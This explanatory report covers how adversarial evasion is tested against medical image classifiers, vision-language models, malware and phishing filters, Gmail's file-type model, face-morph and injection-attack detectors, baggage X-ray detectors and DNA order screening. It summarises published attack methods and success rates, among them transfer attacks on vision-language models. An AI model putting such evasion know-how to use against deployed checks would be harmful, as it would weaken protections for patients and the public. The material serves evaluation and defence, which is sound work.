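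Smaller networks are not always more robust to attack, although some researchers blame medical classifiers' vulnerability on networks that are too large for the task. *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* (2022) compared networks of different sizes after *adversarial training*, which means training a model on inputs generated to fool it. The small ResNet-8 was more robust for chest X-rays and moles, but the much larger ResNet-50 was more robust for cross-sectional scans of the retina.

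Adversarial training also made Joel and colleagues' models much more robust. Under PGD attacks with a budget of 0.002, accuracy rose from 26.9% to 67.7% for CT, from 27.7% to 63.4% for mammograms and from 24.3% to 87.2% for MRI. Much of the fragility therefore came from how the researchers had trained the models rather than from anything unavoidable in medical images.

Fragility can even be useful to a hospital. When Joel and colleagues set aside the fifth of test images whose classification was easiest to change, accuracy on the remaining images, which were unaltered, rose from 75.4% to 81.3% for CT and from 93.6% to 98.8% for MRI. They suggest sending images like those set aside to a radiologist.

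### Tests from 2026

The experiments from 2018 and 2021 used networks that are now old. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, attacked three kinds of network, two of them newer than the ResNet design. Their attack uses an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to redraw the whole X-ray instead of changing its pixels directly. It adjusts the numbers that represent the generator's text prompt until the redrawn X-ray fools the classifier. This method is meant to keep the result looking like a real X-ray.

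On unaltered images, the networks had ROC AUCs of 0.68 to 0.79 for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and 0.78 to 0.83 across 15 diseases. The attack reduced these to between 0.39 and 0.56 for atelectasis and between 0.44 and 0.49 for the 15 diseases, mostly no better than guessing. The best defence that Pal and colleagues tried, a form of adversarial training, raised the ROC AUC under attack from 0.44 to 0.54, still far below the 0.80 on unaltered images.

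A single clinician compared the redrawn X-rays with the originals. The diagnosis stayed the same for 95.9% of the atelectasis images but only 73.8% of the images for the 15 diseases. In the remaining 26.2%, the generator may have changed what the X-ray showed, so the classifier's new prediction might have been correct. Pal and colleagues call this an initial assessment.

They also report that their attack did more damage than PGD, but their version of PGD looks weak. It lowered one undefended network's ROC AUC for atelectasis only from 0.756 to 0.745, whereas white-box PGD had taken all three models to 0.000 in 2018. Even single-step FGSM did more damage in several cases, although its images were more visibly distorted. So the study shows that redrawing can fool these classifiers, but it is poor evidence that redrawing works better than a well-run pixel attack.

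Hospitals are also starting to use *vision-language models*, which take an image and a question and answer in words. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) attacked six of these models using 1,000 medical images, including X-rays, CT scans and ultrasound. Their attack leaves the part of the image that matters for the diagnosis untouched and changes each background pixel value by at most 16 out of 255. It was a transfer attack, developed on four public image models as substitutes for the targets.

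A language model judged how far each answer had shifted towards a wrong but believable diagnosis. Ghosh and colleagues combined this with a measure of how similar the altered image was to the original, to give a score from 0 to 1:

| Target model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| InternVL-8B | 0.67 |
| QwenVL-7B | 0.63 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.41 |
| GPT-5 | 0.41 |
| MedVLM-R1 | 0.34 |

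A score of 0.67 does not mean that the model got 67% of diagnoses wrong, but individual failures could be serious. In one case, a model reported a possible tumour in a brain MRI. After the attack, it described the scan as completely normal. Three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, rated 30 altered images for each type of scan and found the new attack more misleading than two earlier ones.

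Because Gemini 2.5 Pro and MedVLM-R1 had low scores, Ghosh and colleagues suggest that models that reason before answering are inherently more resistant. That is possible, but they did not compare the same model with and without reasoning. The open models may also have resembled the four public models more closely, which would have helped the attack transfer to them. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both released in 2025, so the scores may not hold for their successors.

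On QwenVL, the judge's score for wrong diagnoses also rose with the attack's budget, from 0.43 when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 4 steps to 0.57 with 8 and 0.74 with 16. The largest budget is twice the usual one for CIFAR-10, but here it applies only to the background.

### Who could alter a scan, and why?

An outsider would have to break into a hospital's systems or intercept images on the way to the classifier. Somebody with that access has simpler ways to do harm, such as deleting scans, swapping two patients' files or encrypting the archive for ransom, none of which requires any knowledge of the classifier. Finlayson (2019), in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, doubts that many people would use adversarial attacks to hurt patients. He points out that researchers had known how to hack pacemakers for more than a decade, yet few people seemed motivated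 to do it.

The objection is strong when the attacker wants to cause disruption, but weaker when the attacker wants to go unnoticed. Zhou and colleagues argue that a radiologist would often notice a swapped scan because it would not match the patient's history or earlier images. A tumour forged in the patient's own scan is harder to catch.

An outsider would gain from adding invisible noise to an image mainly when nobody checks the image, or when the classifier decides how closely people check it. In the German mammography programme, two radiologists read every examination, so both would still read it even if an attacker lowered a cancer's score and prevented the software's alert. In the Swedish trial, a lower score could mean one reader instead of two. The danger is greatest with systems that make a diagnosis without a clinician, the first of which the US regulator approved in 2018.

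A **provider** creates and submits the images, so it does not need to break in. Deleting or scrambling files would not help it, because it wants the altered image to survive an audit. Providers also have simpler options, such as submitting a picture of another patient's diseased mole, though Finlayson and colleagues note that software could catch this by comparing the picture with the patient's earlier images. Finlayson thinks many doctors who would never submit a fake image might still choose the most favourable of several real ones, or rotate or rescale it. A convenient camera angle is very weak evidence of fraud, whereas carefully designed noise in a file would be strong evidence if investigators had the original.

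The provider's motive also depends on an insurer using an image classifier to approve payments. In 2019, Finlayson could find no insurer or regulator that did so. He described attacks on imaging systems as hypothetical and said that most machine learning in health care was used to process insurance claims. Companies that run drug trials could have a similar motive to alter the scans taken after treatment if regulators let software measure whether tumours had shrunk.

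A patient usually wants the right diagnosis and rarely handles the image file. Patients may have a reason to fool a classifier that controls access to something they want, such as a prescription or insurance cover, but the doctor is usually better placed to alter the input, as in the opioid example. It is hard to see how a patient would gain by fooling a classifier that reads ordinary screening mammograms.

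### Worst cases and likely ones

Finlayson's first worry about medical machine learning is that models will be used on patients or data that differ from those they were trained on. He does not think adversarial attacks are the biggest problem, or "anywhere close". A hospital with no likely attacker might therefore care more about how often ordinary variation causes errors.

Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, measure this directly. For an image *x* with true class *y*, the tester draws random changes δ from a chosen distribution, within a limit γ, and estimates:

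*R*(*x*, γ) = probability that the model classifies *x* + δ as *y*, given ‖δ‖ ≤ γ

PGD searches for one change that stays within the limit and causes an error. Probabilistic robustness is the share of random changes that do not cause an error.

The two measures can differ completely for the same image. In the linear example with 10,000 pixels, the attacker's changes made the classifier clear the item, while random changes of the same size barely moved the logit. The item's probabilistic robustness would be almost exactly 100%, even though an attacker would succeed every time.

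Zhang and colleagues tested two networks on PathMNIST, a collection of 107,180 images of bowel tissue in nine classes. ResNet-18 classified 90.68% of the unaltered test images correctly. Its probabilistic robustness was 77.03% under changes in colour saturation, 66.03% when the image was out of focus and 40.20% under motion blur. The larger ResNet-50 was more accurate on unaltered images, but its robustness under motion blur was only slightly higher, at 40.74%.

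These figures depend on how much blur the tester adds. They are probably worse than they would be in a clinic, because the collection's standard images are only 28 pixels across and blur can destroy most of the detail. To predict errors in a particular hospital, a tester would need to know how often its equipment blurs images and how badly.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the probabilistic measure is more relevant to real applications than the worst case. That is reasonable for a screening programme in which nobody wants a wrong answer. But an insurer that pays according to the classifier's result would be mistaken to rely on the probabilistic measure, because a dermatologist who gets paid only when the classifier finds melanoma can photograph a lesion from many angles and submit a picture that the classifier labels as melanoma.

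## How well do malware filters withstand evasion?

Malware detection has attracted more research on evasion than any other screening task, partly for practical reasons. A malware author controls the whole file, whereas a fraudster controls only part of a payment record. Data are plentiful because hundreds of thousands of new malicious files appear every day, according to *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* Testers can also run an altered program to see whether it still does harm, while somebody has to judge whether an altered scan still shows the disease.

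Because the file has to keep working, attackers mostly add material that looks harmless and has no effect on what the program does. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, compare this to the good-word attacks on spam filters. Many detectors still add up the evidence for and against a file, so enough harmless-looking features can outweigh the malicious ones. In an earlier test that they cite, added content lowered a PDF detector's scores from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%. (A few detectors rule this out by design, because adding a feature can never lower their score.)

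### Reading a file and running it

Antivirus companies keep how their products work secret, but most products are thought to check a file in stages, starting with the fastest. A *signature* check looks for byte patterns that analysts have extracted from known malware, and takes hundredths of a second. *Static analysis* takes a fraction of a second and examines the file without running it, usually with a model that scores features such as the file's size and the strings it contains. *Dynamic analysis* runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what the program does, and often takes several seconds.

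Dynamic analysis should be harder to fool than static analysis, because padding a file with material that never runs does not change its behaviour. But some malware can detect a sandbox and delay its harmful actions, and operators can't let every program run for long. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* notes that dynamic analysis is often less accurate than static analysis when used alone. Most evasion research concerns static analysis, and testers also have better tools for it.

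### Chrome's phishing filter

An early test of a filter in everyday use involved web pages instead of programs. Google's Chrome browser has a built-in classifier for phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. The classifier runs on the user's computer, so anyone can take it apart. In 2016, when Chrome had more than a billion users, Liang, Su and colleagues did so in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*.

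Liang and colleagues found a Google logistic regression model with 2,130 scoring rules, which used 1,009 features such as particular words on the page. Google had hidden the features by hashing them, which means replacing each with a code that nobody can reverse directly. But anyone can hash a guess and see whether the codes match. The researchers hashed large collections of text, identified 815 of the features, and fully recovered 84.8% of the rules.

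All 100 real phishing pages in one test evaded the classifier after at most five suspicious features on each were removed or disguised. On one page, small changes to four terms lowered the score from 0.9986 to 0.4591, below the classifier's threshold of 0.5.

Chrome also checked addresses against a blacklist of known phishing sites. It had Google's servers examine an unlisted page more closely only if the small classifier on the user's computer had flagged it, so a phisher who evaded that classifier also avoided the server check.

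Google later added a neural network that examines a shrunken screenshot of the page. Miao, Feng and colleagues, in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023), altered 135 real phishing pages that this network had caught, and all of them then evaded detection. Preparing each page took 10.7 minutes on average without a graphics processor. The 2016 method still worked on the older classifier.

The changes were hard to see. In a test, 23 computer science students correctly pointed out the alterations on 34% of the altered pages but also reported alterations on 33% of the untouched ones.

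Simple defences helped. After Miao and colleagues retrained the network on 50 of the altered pages, it caught the other 85. Smoothing the screenshots instead of retraining let it catch 92 of the 135. Neither test used an adaptive attack, so both results may be too optimistic.

### Gmail's file-type model

Gmail has a similar weak point. After a quick signature check, Magika and some older tools identify an attachment's file type, and the type determines which specialised scanner examines it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when somebody deliberately makes Magika misidentify a file. The team included several of Magika's developers and had Gmail's permission.

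Google had published the same model that Gmail was using, so this was a white-box attack. The researchers' program used the gradient to find the bytes that most affected Magika's output, tried new values for them and kept the best. At first, the researchers didn't require the altered files to still open. Changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify about 90% of the test files.

They then restricted the attack to bytes that can change without damaging the file, such as those in comments. They tested seven common formats, including PDF, Word and ZIP. Changing 13 bytes was enough for the attack to succeed on at least 90% of files in every format, and with more changes it always succeeded. Those 13 bytes were about 0.8% of Magika's input, because it reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, even if the file is several megabytes long.

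The 90% refers only to misidentifying files, not to delivering malware. To test the whole system, the researchers sent one malicious PDF between accounts they controlled, and Gmail delivered it. They had chosen a PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, and they had to remove its file extension because Gmail seemed to send anything labelled as a PDF straight to the PDF scanner. A recipient might have trouble opening a file without an extension, although it opened normally on one version of Linux. The test shows that the attack can work, but one file is not enough to estimate how often it would.

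**Why a small component matters.** Magika identifies about 99% of ordinary files correctly, so it hardly seems like the part to worry about. Suppose that the PDF scanner catches 95% of malicious PDFs and that the other scanners catch only 5% of them, because they look for the wrong things. The detection rate then depends on how many PDFs go to the wrong scanner:

| | Sent to the wrong scanner | Malicious PDFs caught |
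|---|---|---|
| Ordinary files | 1% | 94.1% |
| Attack on the original model | 90% | 14.0% |
| Attack on a hardened model | 20% | 77.0% |

In the ordinary test, the file-type model's mistakes lower the detection rate by less than one percentage point. Under attack, they lower it by 81 points. Improving the PDF scanner from 95% to 99% would barely help, because it would raise the detection rate under attack only from 14.0% to 14.4%. (These scanner figures are invented, and Gmail's other checks would catch some of the misrouted files.)

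The simplest remedy was to retrain the model and keep the new version private. An attack designed on one version and limited to 10 changed bytes fooled another version only 35% of the time. But an attacker could train several substitutes and look for changes that fooled all of them, which raised the success rate close to its white-box level. Hiding which bytes the model read failed for the same reason. Adversarial training made the model noticeably less accurate on ordinary files.

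The fix Google deployed scrambles the file's bytes with a secret key before they reach the model. It uses a single round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally has at least ten. More rounds made the model much less accurate because they destroy the patterns it learns from. One round preserves enough of those patterns, but an attacker without the key still cannot predict how changing a byte in the file will change the model's input.

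Nasr and colleagues tested keyed scrambling against an attacker who had trained 512 substitute models with different keys. When the attacker changed 50 bytes, the attack succeeded 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

This is a big improvement, but it depends on secrecy. An attacker could still succeed by obtaining the private model and its key, or by sending Gmail a very large number of test files. Nasr and colleagues say their aim was only to stop Magika from being the weakest part of the system.

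### Detectors built in stages

*Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* builds a three-stage detector from public parts, because antivirus companies don't publish their designs. The stages are a set of 236 signatures, a static model made of decision trees, and a neural network for dynamic analysis. The network analyzes reports from an emulator, which imitates Windows and records what each program tries to do.

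In the standard version, every file that the first two stages have not flagged goes to the emulator. Nearly all harmless programs therefore pass through all three stages, and the average file takes at least four seconds. To save time, the faster versions let the static model clear files as well as block them. If *p* is the static model's estimate of the probability that a file is malware, then:

- *p* ≤ δ: the system passes the file as harmless.
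- *p* ≥ 1 − δ: the system blocks it.
- Anything in between goes to the emulator.

The researchers built three faster versions, which differed in how much data they used to train the later stages, and tried 12 values of δ in each. With the standard version, that made 37 configurations, all with false positive rates of about 1%. Most of the faster ones took roughly a tenth as long per file as the standard version. Even the quickest to train caught about 96% of the malware in the ordinary test, so there seemed little reason to use the standard version.

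The researchers then altered 700 malicious programs by padding them or adding material from harmless ones. The standard system had the highest worst-case detection rate under almost all the threat models, and tied for the highest when the attacker had a copy of the static model but not the signatures. The versions with both models trained on reduced data did worst, although the best of them averaged less than 10% below the standard system.

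Under the time-saving rule at the highest δ, about 0.037, an attacker only has to get the static model's estimate below 3.7% to keep a file from reaching the emulator. Sending more files to the emulator would not have helped the quickest-to-train system much, because its last stage was trained on so few examples that it stopped almost no attacks that got past the first two.

Signatures are the oldest of the three methods, yet they did much of the work. For the standard system, the share of attacks they stopped depended on whether the attacker knew them:

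| What the attacker knows | Attacks stopped by signatures |
|---|---|
| Neither the signatures nor the static model | about 75% |
| The signatures | about 25% |
| The static model | about 75% |
| Both | about 25% |

Material copied from harmless programs sometimes matched a signature, but an attacker who knew the signatures could avoid copying that material. Many products store their signatures on the customer's computer, where an attacker could read them, so the lower figure is the safer one to plan for. Even that figure may be optimistic for new malware. The malicious test files come from an existing dataset and date from April 2022, while the signatures date from April 2025, so analysts had three years to write signatures for them.

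The worst-case detection rates are also upper bounds, because the researchers did not attack the dynamic stage directly. Waiting for the emulator after every small change would have taken too long, so they designed their attacks against the early stages or a substitute and then tried them on the whole system.

The attacks also slowed the system down, even when they failed. Added material made the files larger, so extracting their features took longer. More importantly, files that got past the first two stages went to the emulator, which took about 8 seconds per file. A thousand such files would keep one emulator busy for over two hours. The researchers plan to study whether an attacker could deliberately overload a detector this way.

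Commercial products vary widely in how well they resist evasion. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) tested altered malware on VirusTotal, which ran 70 antivirus engines at the time. Most of the ten products the researchers considered best held up well, though some were less resilient. Some other engines missed many of the altered files from most of the researchers' tools.

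### Does a robustness score last?

Drift makes malware detectors less accurate even if nobody attacks them. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) examines whether drift also makes them easier to attack. The study tested seven kinds of model on Android apps from 2008 to 2020. Some models used static features, such as the permissions an app requests, and others used dynamic features, which are counts of the requests an app makes to the operating system while running. The researchers trained models on one year's apps and tested them on later years. They also tried retraining on all data up to a given year.

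The attack was FGSM, designed on a simple substitute model and limited to a few features per app. These are the results for apps run on real phones, where the last column compares accuracy under attack with the result for apps from the training year:

| Features and training | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under attack | Loss since the training year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, one year | 86.1% | 59.6% | 9.6 points |
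| Static, all years so far | 87.4% | 61.5% | 1.4 points |
| Dynamic, one year | 78.2% | 77.3% | 16.9 points |
| Dynamic, all years so far | 69.3% | 66.6% | 18.7 points |

Robustness scores go out of date. For models trained on a single year, the loss generally grew with the number of years between training and testing. The rank correlation was between 0.56 and 0.76, where 1 means that a longer gap always brought a larger loss.

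That doesn't necessarily mean the attack became more effective. With dynamic features and one year of training, the attack lowered accuracy by less than one point, so nearly all of the 16.9-point loss must have come from ordinary ageing. There is better evidence that it became more effective against models using static features. Their accuracy under attack sometimes fell faster than their ordinary accuracy, especially when they were trained on the earliest years, though not consistently. Retraining helped the static models a lot but not the dynamic ones, perhaps because old data interfered with learning newer behaviour.

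The researchers altered lists of features rather than working apps, and FGSM is a weak attack, so the figures are a poor guide to how often real malware would evade the filters. They also tried a second attack, which had a success rate of zero. That result is weak evidence of robustness, because converting the altered features back to valid values had undone most or all of the changes.

New software contains features that were absent from older detectors' training data. In a collection of 224,965 apps from Google's store, Herzog and colleagues found that 85% of the distinct features in the test period had never appeared in the training year. Many of those features may be rare, so they may harm a detector with a fixed list of features less than that figure suggests. A typical list of 10,000 features covered a median of 28% of an app's features in the training year and 27% afterwards, so it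 left out most of a typical app's features from the start.

The ranking of detectors can also change as they age. *EXE-Bench* compared 30 Windows detectors, using files up to five years newer than the training data and attacks that ranged from a few changed bytes to megabytes of added content. Most of the neural networks did well only right after deployment. Models that used expert-designed features held up better over time and under attack, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy at release could easily choose the wrong detector.

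Keeping a detector up to date does not make it robust. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* tested a Windows detector that operators regularly adjust to new malware using a few labelled examples. Projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks on its features succeeded every time, while an attack that altered real programs succeeded 13% of the time. Training against each attack cut those rates to as little as 3.2% and 5.1% respectively, but training against one gave no protection against the other, so a good robustness score against PGD does not show that a detector can resist altered programs.

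## How are checks on faces, baggage and DNA orders tested against evasion?

Training a malware detector against one attack can leave it open to another, and software that checks passport photos has the same weakness. A *face morph* is a photo blended from two people's faces. If a passport office accepts it, both people can travel on the same passport, because each resembles the photo. The passport is genuine, so a check for forgery finds nothing wrong.

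Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, write that making a morph takes little expertise and that nobody knows how many are in use. People are poor at spotting morphs. At a workshop in May 2026, the psychologist David Robertson described a study in which untrained observers accepted just over two thirds of evenly blended morphs as pictures of the fraudster. Telling observers about morphs improved their results by only 10%, and other studies found that people who check faces professionally did no better than the public, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*.

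Face recognition software can match a morph, a photo that blends two people's faces, to both of them. An automatic border gate compares the passport photo with a live picture and opens if the two are similar enough. In NIST's *FATE MORPH*, a public evaluation, testers set the threshold so that only 1 in 10,000 comparisons between ordinary photos of different people produces a match, then count the morphs that match both of the people in them. Morphs can match more often than that rate suggests because a morph is partly a photo of the traveller.

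Mei Ngan, who works on the evaluation, showed results for five leading developers at the same workshop. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports that their software had become much better at recognising people over seven years, but its vulnerability to morphs had fallen little if at all. One likely reason is that software designed to recognise a face after years of ageing must tolerate some differences between photos, and a good morph may differ from a person's real photo no more than that.

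### NIST's test of morph detectors

NIST therefore also tests programs built specifically to detect morphs. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on photos they have never seen. Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*, describe three tiers of morph:

| Tier | How people make the morphs | One of the sets used in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | Websites and phone apps, which leave visible blemishes | 1,183 morphs from an online tool |
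| Automated | Research software that can produce them in bulk | 2,464 morphs from University of Bologna software |
| High quality | Commercial tools and manual work, with few visible blemishes | 323 morphs |

To measure false alarms, the researchers used about a million mugshots and 872,000 visa photos. NIST's current summary table gives each detector's *miss rate*, the share of morphs it fails to flag, at a false positive rate of 0.3%. (The official names are "morphing attack classification error rate" and "bona fide sample classification error rate".)

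Morphs, like card fraud, are very rare. If an office receives 1,000,000 photos and 100 are morphs, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 10,000 genuine photos, while one set to 0.3% would flag about 3,000.

*Single-image* detectors examine only the suspect photo for traces left by the morphing software, such as odd skin texture or blurred edges around the iris. *Two-image* (or differential) detectors compare the suspect photo with one known to be genuine, such as a live picture from a border gate. They usually use face recognition to look for differences in identity between the photos, so they depend less on the traces of any particular program. Ageing and injury can also make two photos of the same person differ, which causes some false alarms.

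A two-image detector suits a border gate, where the traveller stands in front of a camera. It is harder to use on a first passport application sent by post or online, because the passport office may have no trusted photo of the applicant.

### Familiar and unfamiliar morphs

In 2020, single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs at a false positive rate of 1%. The exception, a detector from the University of Bologna, missed only 5% of the morphs made with the university's own techniques but virtually all of those from the online tool. If NIST had tested it only on Bologna's morphs, it would have looked nearly ready for use.

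Printing and rescanning a photo, as routinely happens with postal applications, also made detection less reliable. The Bologna detector's miss rate rose by 49% on morphs it had caught as digital files. Most of the other detectors appeared to flag the majority of scanned photos, including genuine ones.

Detectors have improved a great deal since then, but they still do worse on morphs made with unfamiliar software. NIST reported in August 2025 that the best single-image detectors could catch up to 100% of morphs at a false positive rate of 1% if they had trained on examples from the same software. On morphs from unfamiliar software, detection could fall well below 40%. The best two-image detectors caught between 72% and 90%, and their results varied less across different kinds of morph.

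A border agency can use the mixture formula from the spam example to compare the two types of detector. Suppose a single-image detector catches every morph made with familiar software and 35% of those made with unfamiliar software, while a two-image detector catches 72% of both. The two-image detector catches more morphs overall once more than about 43% come from unfamiliar software. Forgers choose their software, so the agency has little reason to expect the share to stay below that.

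In May 2026, Ngan said that one of the leading two-image detectors would catch roughly 72% of morphs at a false positive rate of 1%. That equals the bottom of the range from the previous August, so it doesn't show progress, although the two figures may come from different sets of morphs. The threshold is also looser than in NIST's table, and at a false positive rate of 0.3% the same detector would catch the same number of morphs at best. In the example of a million photos, the detector at the 1% rate would find 72 of the 100 morphs among roughly 10,000 flagged photos, a precision of about 0.7%.

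Ngan suggested running such detectors in the background and investigating the flagged cases afterwards. This would help agencies learn how common morphs are without stopping thousands of honest travellers, but by then a person using a morph would already have crossed the border.

secunet, a German security company, says that its two-image detector caught 82% of NIST's manually made morphs at a false positive rate of about 1%, and 94% at about 4%. In the passport example, the looser setting would find 12 more morphs and flag about 30,000 more genuine photos, or 2,500 extra checks for each extra morph. An agency might accept that for a small group of high-risk applications but hardly for all of them.

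New kinds of morph keep appearing. Older programs line up the two faces by landmarks such as the eyes and mouth, then blend them, which can leave visible flaws. Kiran Raja, a researcher at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, told the May workshop that image generators called diffusion models can avoid those flaws, and that the morphs they produce are the hardest to detect. NIST recently added two diffusion methods to its test.

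Raja recommends training detectors on diffusion morphs, which should help them detect that kind of morph but not necessarily the next kind. *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack* (2026) cites a study in which detectors tuned to one morphing technique worked poorly on others. SelfMAD, a more general approach, simulates the traces that morphing leaves without making any morphs, so the detector does not learn traces specific to one program. Its developers found that this improved detection of unfamiliar morphs.

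NIST's test measures how well detectors catch unfamiliar morphs, but it doesn't include morphs adapted to fool a particular detector. A forger who could query a detector might make several morphs and submit the one it scored as least suspicious, so miss rates could then be higher than those NIST measured.

A morph that a detector misses is harmless if the border gate would reject it anyway. A 2025 standard, ISO/IEC 20059, defines a relevant measure called morphing attack potential. Testers compare each morph with several pictures of the people in it, using several face recognition systems, and record how many pictures match on how many systems. The results could help testers concentrate on morphs that would get somebody through a gate.

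### Fakes held up to a camera

Banks and governments also let people prove their identity remotely by showing their face to a phone or computer. In a *presentation attack*, someone shows the camera or sensor a fake, such as a printed photo or a mask. ISO/IEC 30107-3 (2023), an international standard, describes how to test defences against these attacks. Testers have to make fakes and try them, since a collection of genuine faces would contain no attacks.

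ISO/IEC warn that error rates from testing a biometric system against fakes are much less general than those from an ordinary biometric test. If a laboratory tests face recognition on a representative group of people, adding more people should not change the error rates much. But nobody can assemble a representative group of fakes. For fingerprints alone, the material, thickness, moisture and age of a fake can all matter, and ISO/IEC estimate that current materials allow tens of thousands of kinds. Testing them properly would take hundreds of thousands of attempts, and the results would not carry over to a new material.

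For this reason, testers should report each kind of fake separately. ISO/IEC give an example with two systems and ten kinds of fake:

| | Detection rate on nine kinds | Detection rate on the tenth kind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| System 2 | 85% | 85% | 85% |

System 1 has the better average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth kind of fake can get past it every time. System 2 is therefore safer, unless the operator can stop people from using that kind.

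Results also depend on the tester. A skilled tester may succeed with a fake that failed for somebody else, so ISO/IEC caution that another laboratory may not get the same error rate. They suggest assuming that attackers always use the best possible fakes. Small changes to the product can make earlier results useless.

Chance also affects test results, even for a single kind of fake. If a system stops all 100 attempts with one mask, its true miss rate for that mask could still be about 3%, the upper 95% confidence limit. At that rate, someone who could make 20 independent attempts would have about a 46% chance of getting through at least once. The laboratory figure doesn't include the protection an operator gains by locking an account after a few failures.

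In NIST's test of software for detecting fakes, some programs caught two or three types of attack, but none caught every type, Ngan said in Biometric Update's *NIST unmasks results of presentation attack detection and image defect software testing*. When the testers combined four of the best programs for detecting impersonation, the combination did better than any of the four alone.

### Images fed past the camera

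ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only what happens in front of the camera or sensor. In an *injection attack*, the attacker replaces the picture after capture, so the recognition software receives a recorded or generated face as if the camera had just captured it. According to *Injection attack* (Carta, 2025), this appeals to attackers because good detectors easily recognise a screen held up to a camera, while an injected video involves no screen and loses little or no image quality.

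*Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024), a specification from the European standards body CEN, distinguishes the injected material, such as a deepfake video, from the method of getting it into the system. A defence can work against either, for example by finding signs of manipulation in the face or by detecting that the camera is not real.

The laboratory first looks for an attack that gets through, then checks whether it can repeat the attack. It also rates the attack's difficulty, using factors such as the time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the product it required. The laboratory must also test the product with legitimate users, so that a product cannot pass by rejecting everybody.

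The specification has three levels. Persona (2026), a company that sells identity checks, summarises the minimum amount of testing:

| Level | Kinds of injected material | Methods of injection |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | None; the vendor issues a statement | None |
| Substantial | At least 10 | At least 2 |
| High | At least 15 | At least 3 |

A product can therefore comply at the Basic level without anybody attacking it. The other levels require real attacks, but 15 kinds of material are a small sample of what an attacker could generate.

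Each level also limits the difficulty of the attacks a product must withstand. David Yambay of iBeta, a laboratory that sells these tests, believes the limits are 39 points for Substantial and 49 for High, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a sponsored post. On those figures, a 45-point attack could defeat a product that had legitimately passed at the Substantial level. An attack may also score fewer points as tools get cheaper and easier to use, so a product that passed could later be vulnerable to an attack whose score has fallen within its level's limit.

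A pass at the Substantial or High level is evidence that a competent laboratory, with limited time, found no repeatable attack within that level of difficulty. It does not measure how likely a real attack is to succeed. Carta, who edited the specification and runs a product-testing laboratory, says that no system is invulnerable. A pass also doesn't cover presentation attacks, which the specification leaves to ISO/IEC 30107-3. That standard excludes the security of the system as a whole. Laboratories use numbered levels both for presentation attacks and for the attacks this specification covers, so a buyer who sees only "Level 2" on a certificate needs to ask which kind was tested.

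According to Yambay, iBeta's injection test gives credit if any part of the system stops the attack, whether or not the vendor designed that part to detect injections. The result is therefore closer to what a bank needs to know than one model's detection rate, because the bank cares whether the impostor gets an account.

CEN approved the specification provisionally, for an initial three years. ISO/IEC are drafting an international version, which iBeta expects in 2027. They have also approved work on a separate standard for testing biometric deepfake detection.

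### Baggage X-rays

Checkpoints use software to find prohibited items in X-ray images of luggage. An attacker cannot normally edit these images, because the checkpoint's own scanner produces them, so changing pixel values with PGD is a poor model of the threat. The attacker does control the contents of the bag, and testers therefore have to find out whether a physical object can affect the software when scanned by a real machine.

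In *X-Adv* (2023), Liu, Guo and colleagues tested whether specially designed objects placed in luggage could deceive detectors used in X-ray screening. They experimented on digital images, then made the objects and scanned them with a commercial X-ray security system. The objects deceived detectors in both settings, and the researchers concluded that the threat was serious.

The physical test shows that such objects can be made and can still deceive a detector after a real scan. For the attack to be feasible, the attacker must also get the prohibited item past the checkpoint, where a human screener may see it on the same image or open the bag because the added object looks odd. The study tested the detection software, so its results apply most directly to a checkpoint where the software decides which bags a person examines.

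Detectors, scanners and packing habits vary from place to place, so one team's results cannot show how much attacks would reduce detection at a typical airport. Liu and colleagues published their code and a dataset of physical attacks, which lets other researchers check their work. Developers can also train on those images, but a high score on the dataset would then be weak evidence that a detector would catch newly designed objects.

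### Orders for DNA

DNA synthesis companies screen orders for genes that encode hazardous proteins. This checkpoint is important because a design on a computer does no harm until somebody makes it. The screening software has to recognise variants of these proteins as well as the natural versions, and AI protein design tools have made variants easier to produce.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), part of Microsoft's Paraphrase Project, tested whether the screening software that DNA companies use would catch variants of proteins of concern. The team generated the variants with openly available design software. Thousands went undetected, and some screening tools detected them much less reliably than others.

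The team developed and deployed patches during the project. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues' account of the process, reports a final detection rate averaging 97% across the tools. That is a strong result for a repair to software already in use, but the figure should be interpreted with some caution.

The 97% detection rate covers only the variants that seemed most likely to keep working like the natural protein. That restriction makes sense because a harmless variant is not a feasible attack. However, the team judged function with computer metrics rather than laboratory measurements. Some of the variants that still escape detection may be harmless, and some of those left out of the calculation may work. The true detection rate for working variants could therefore be higher or lower.

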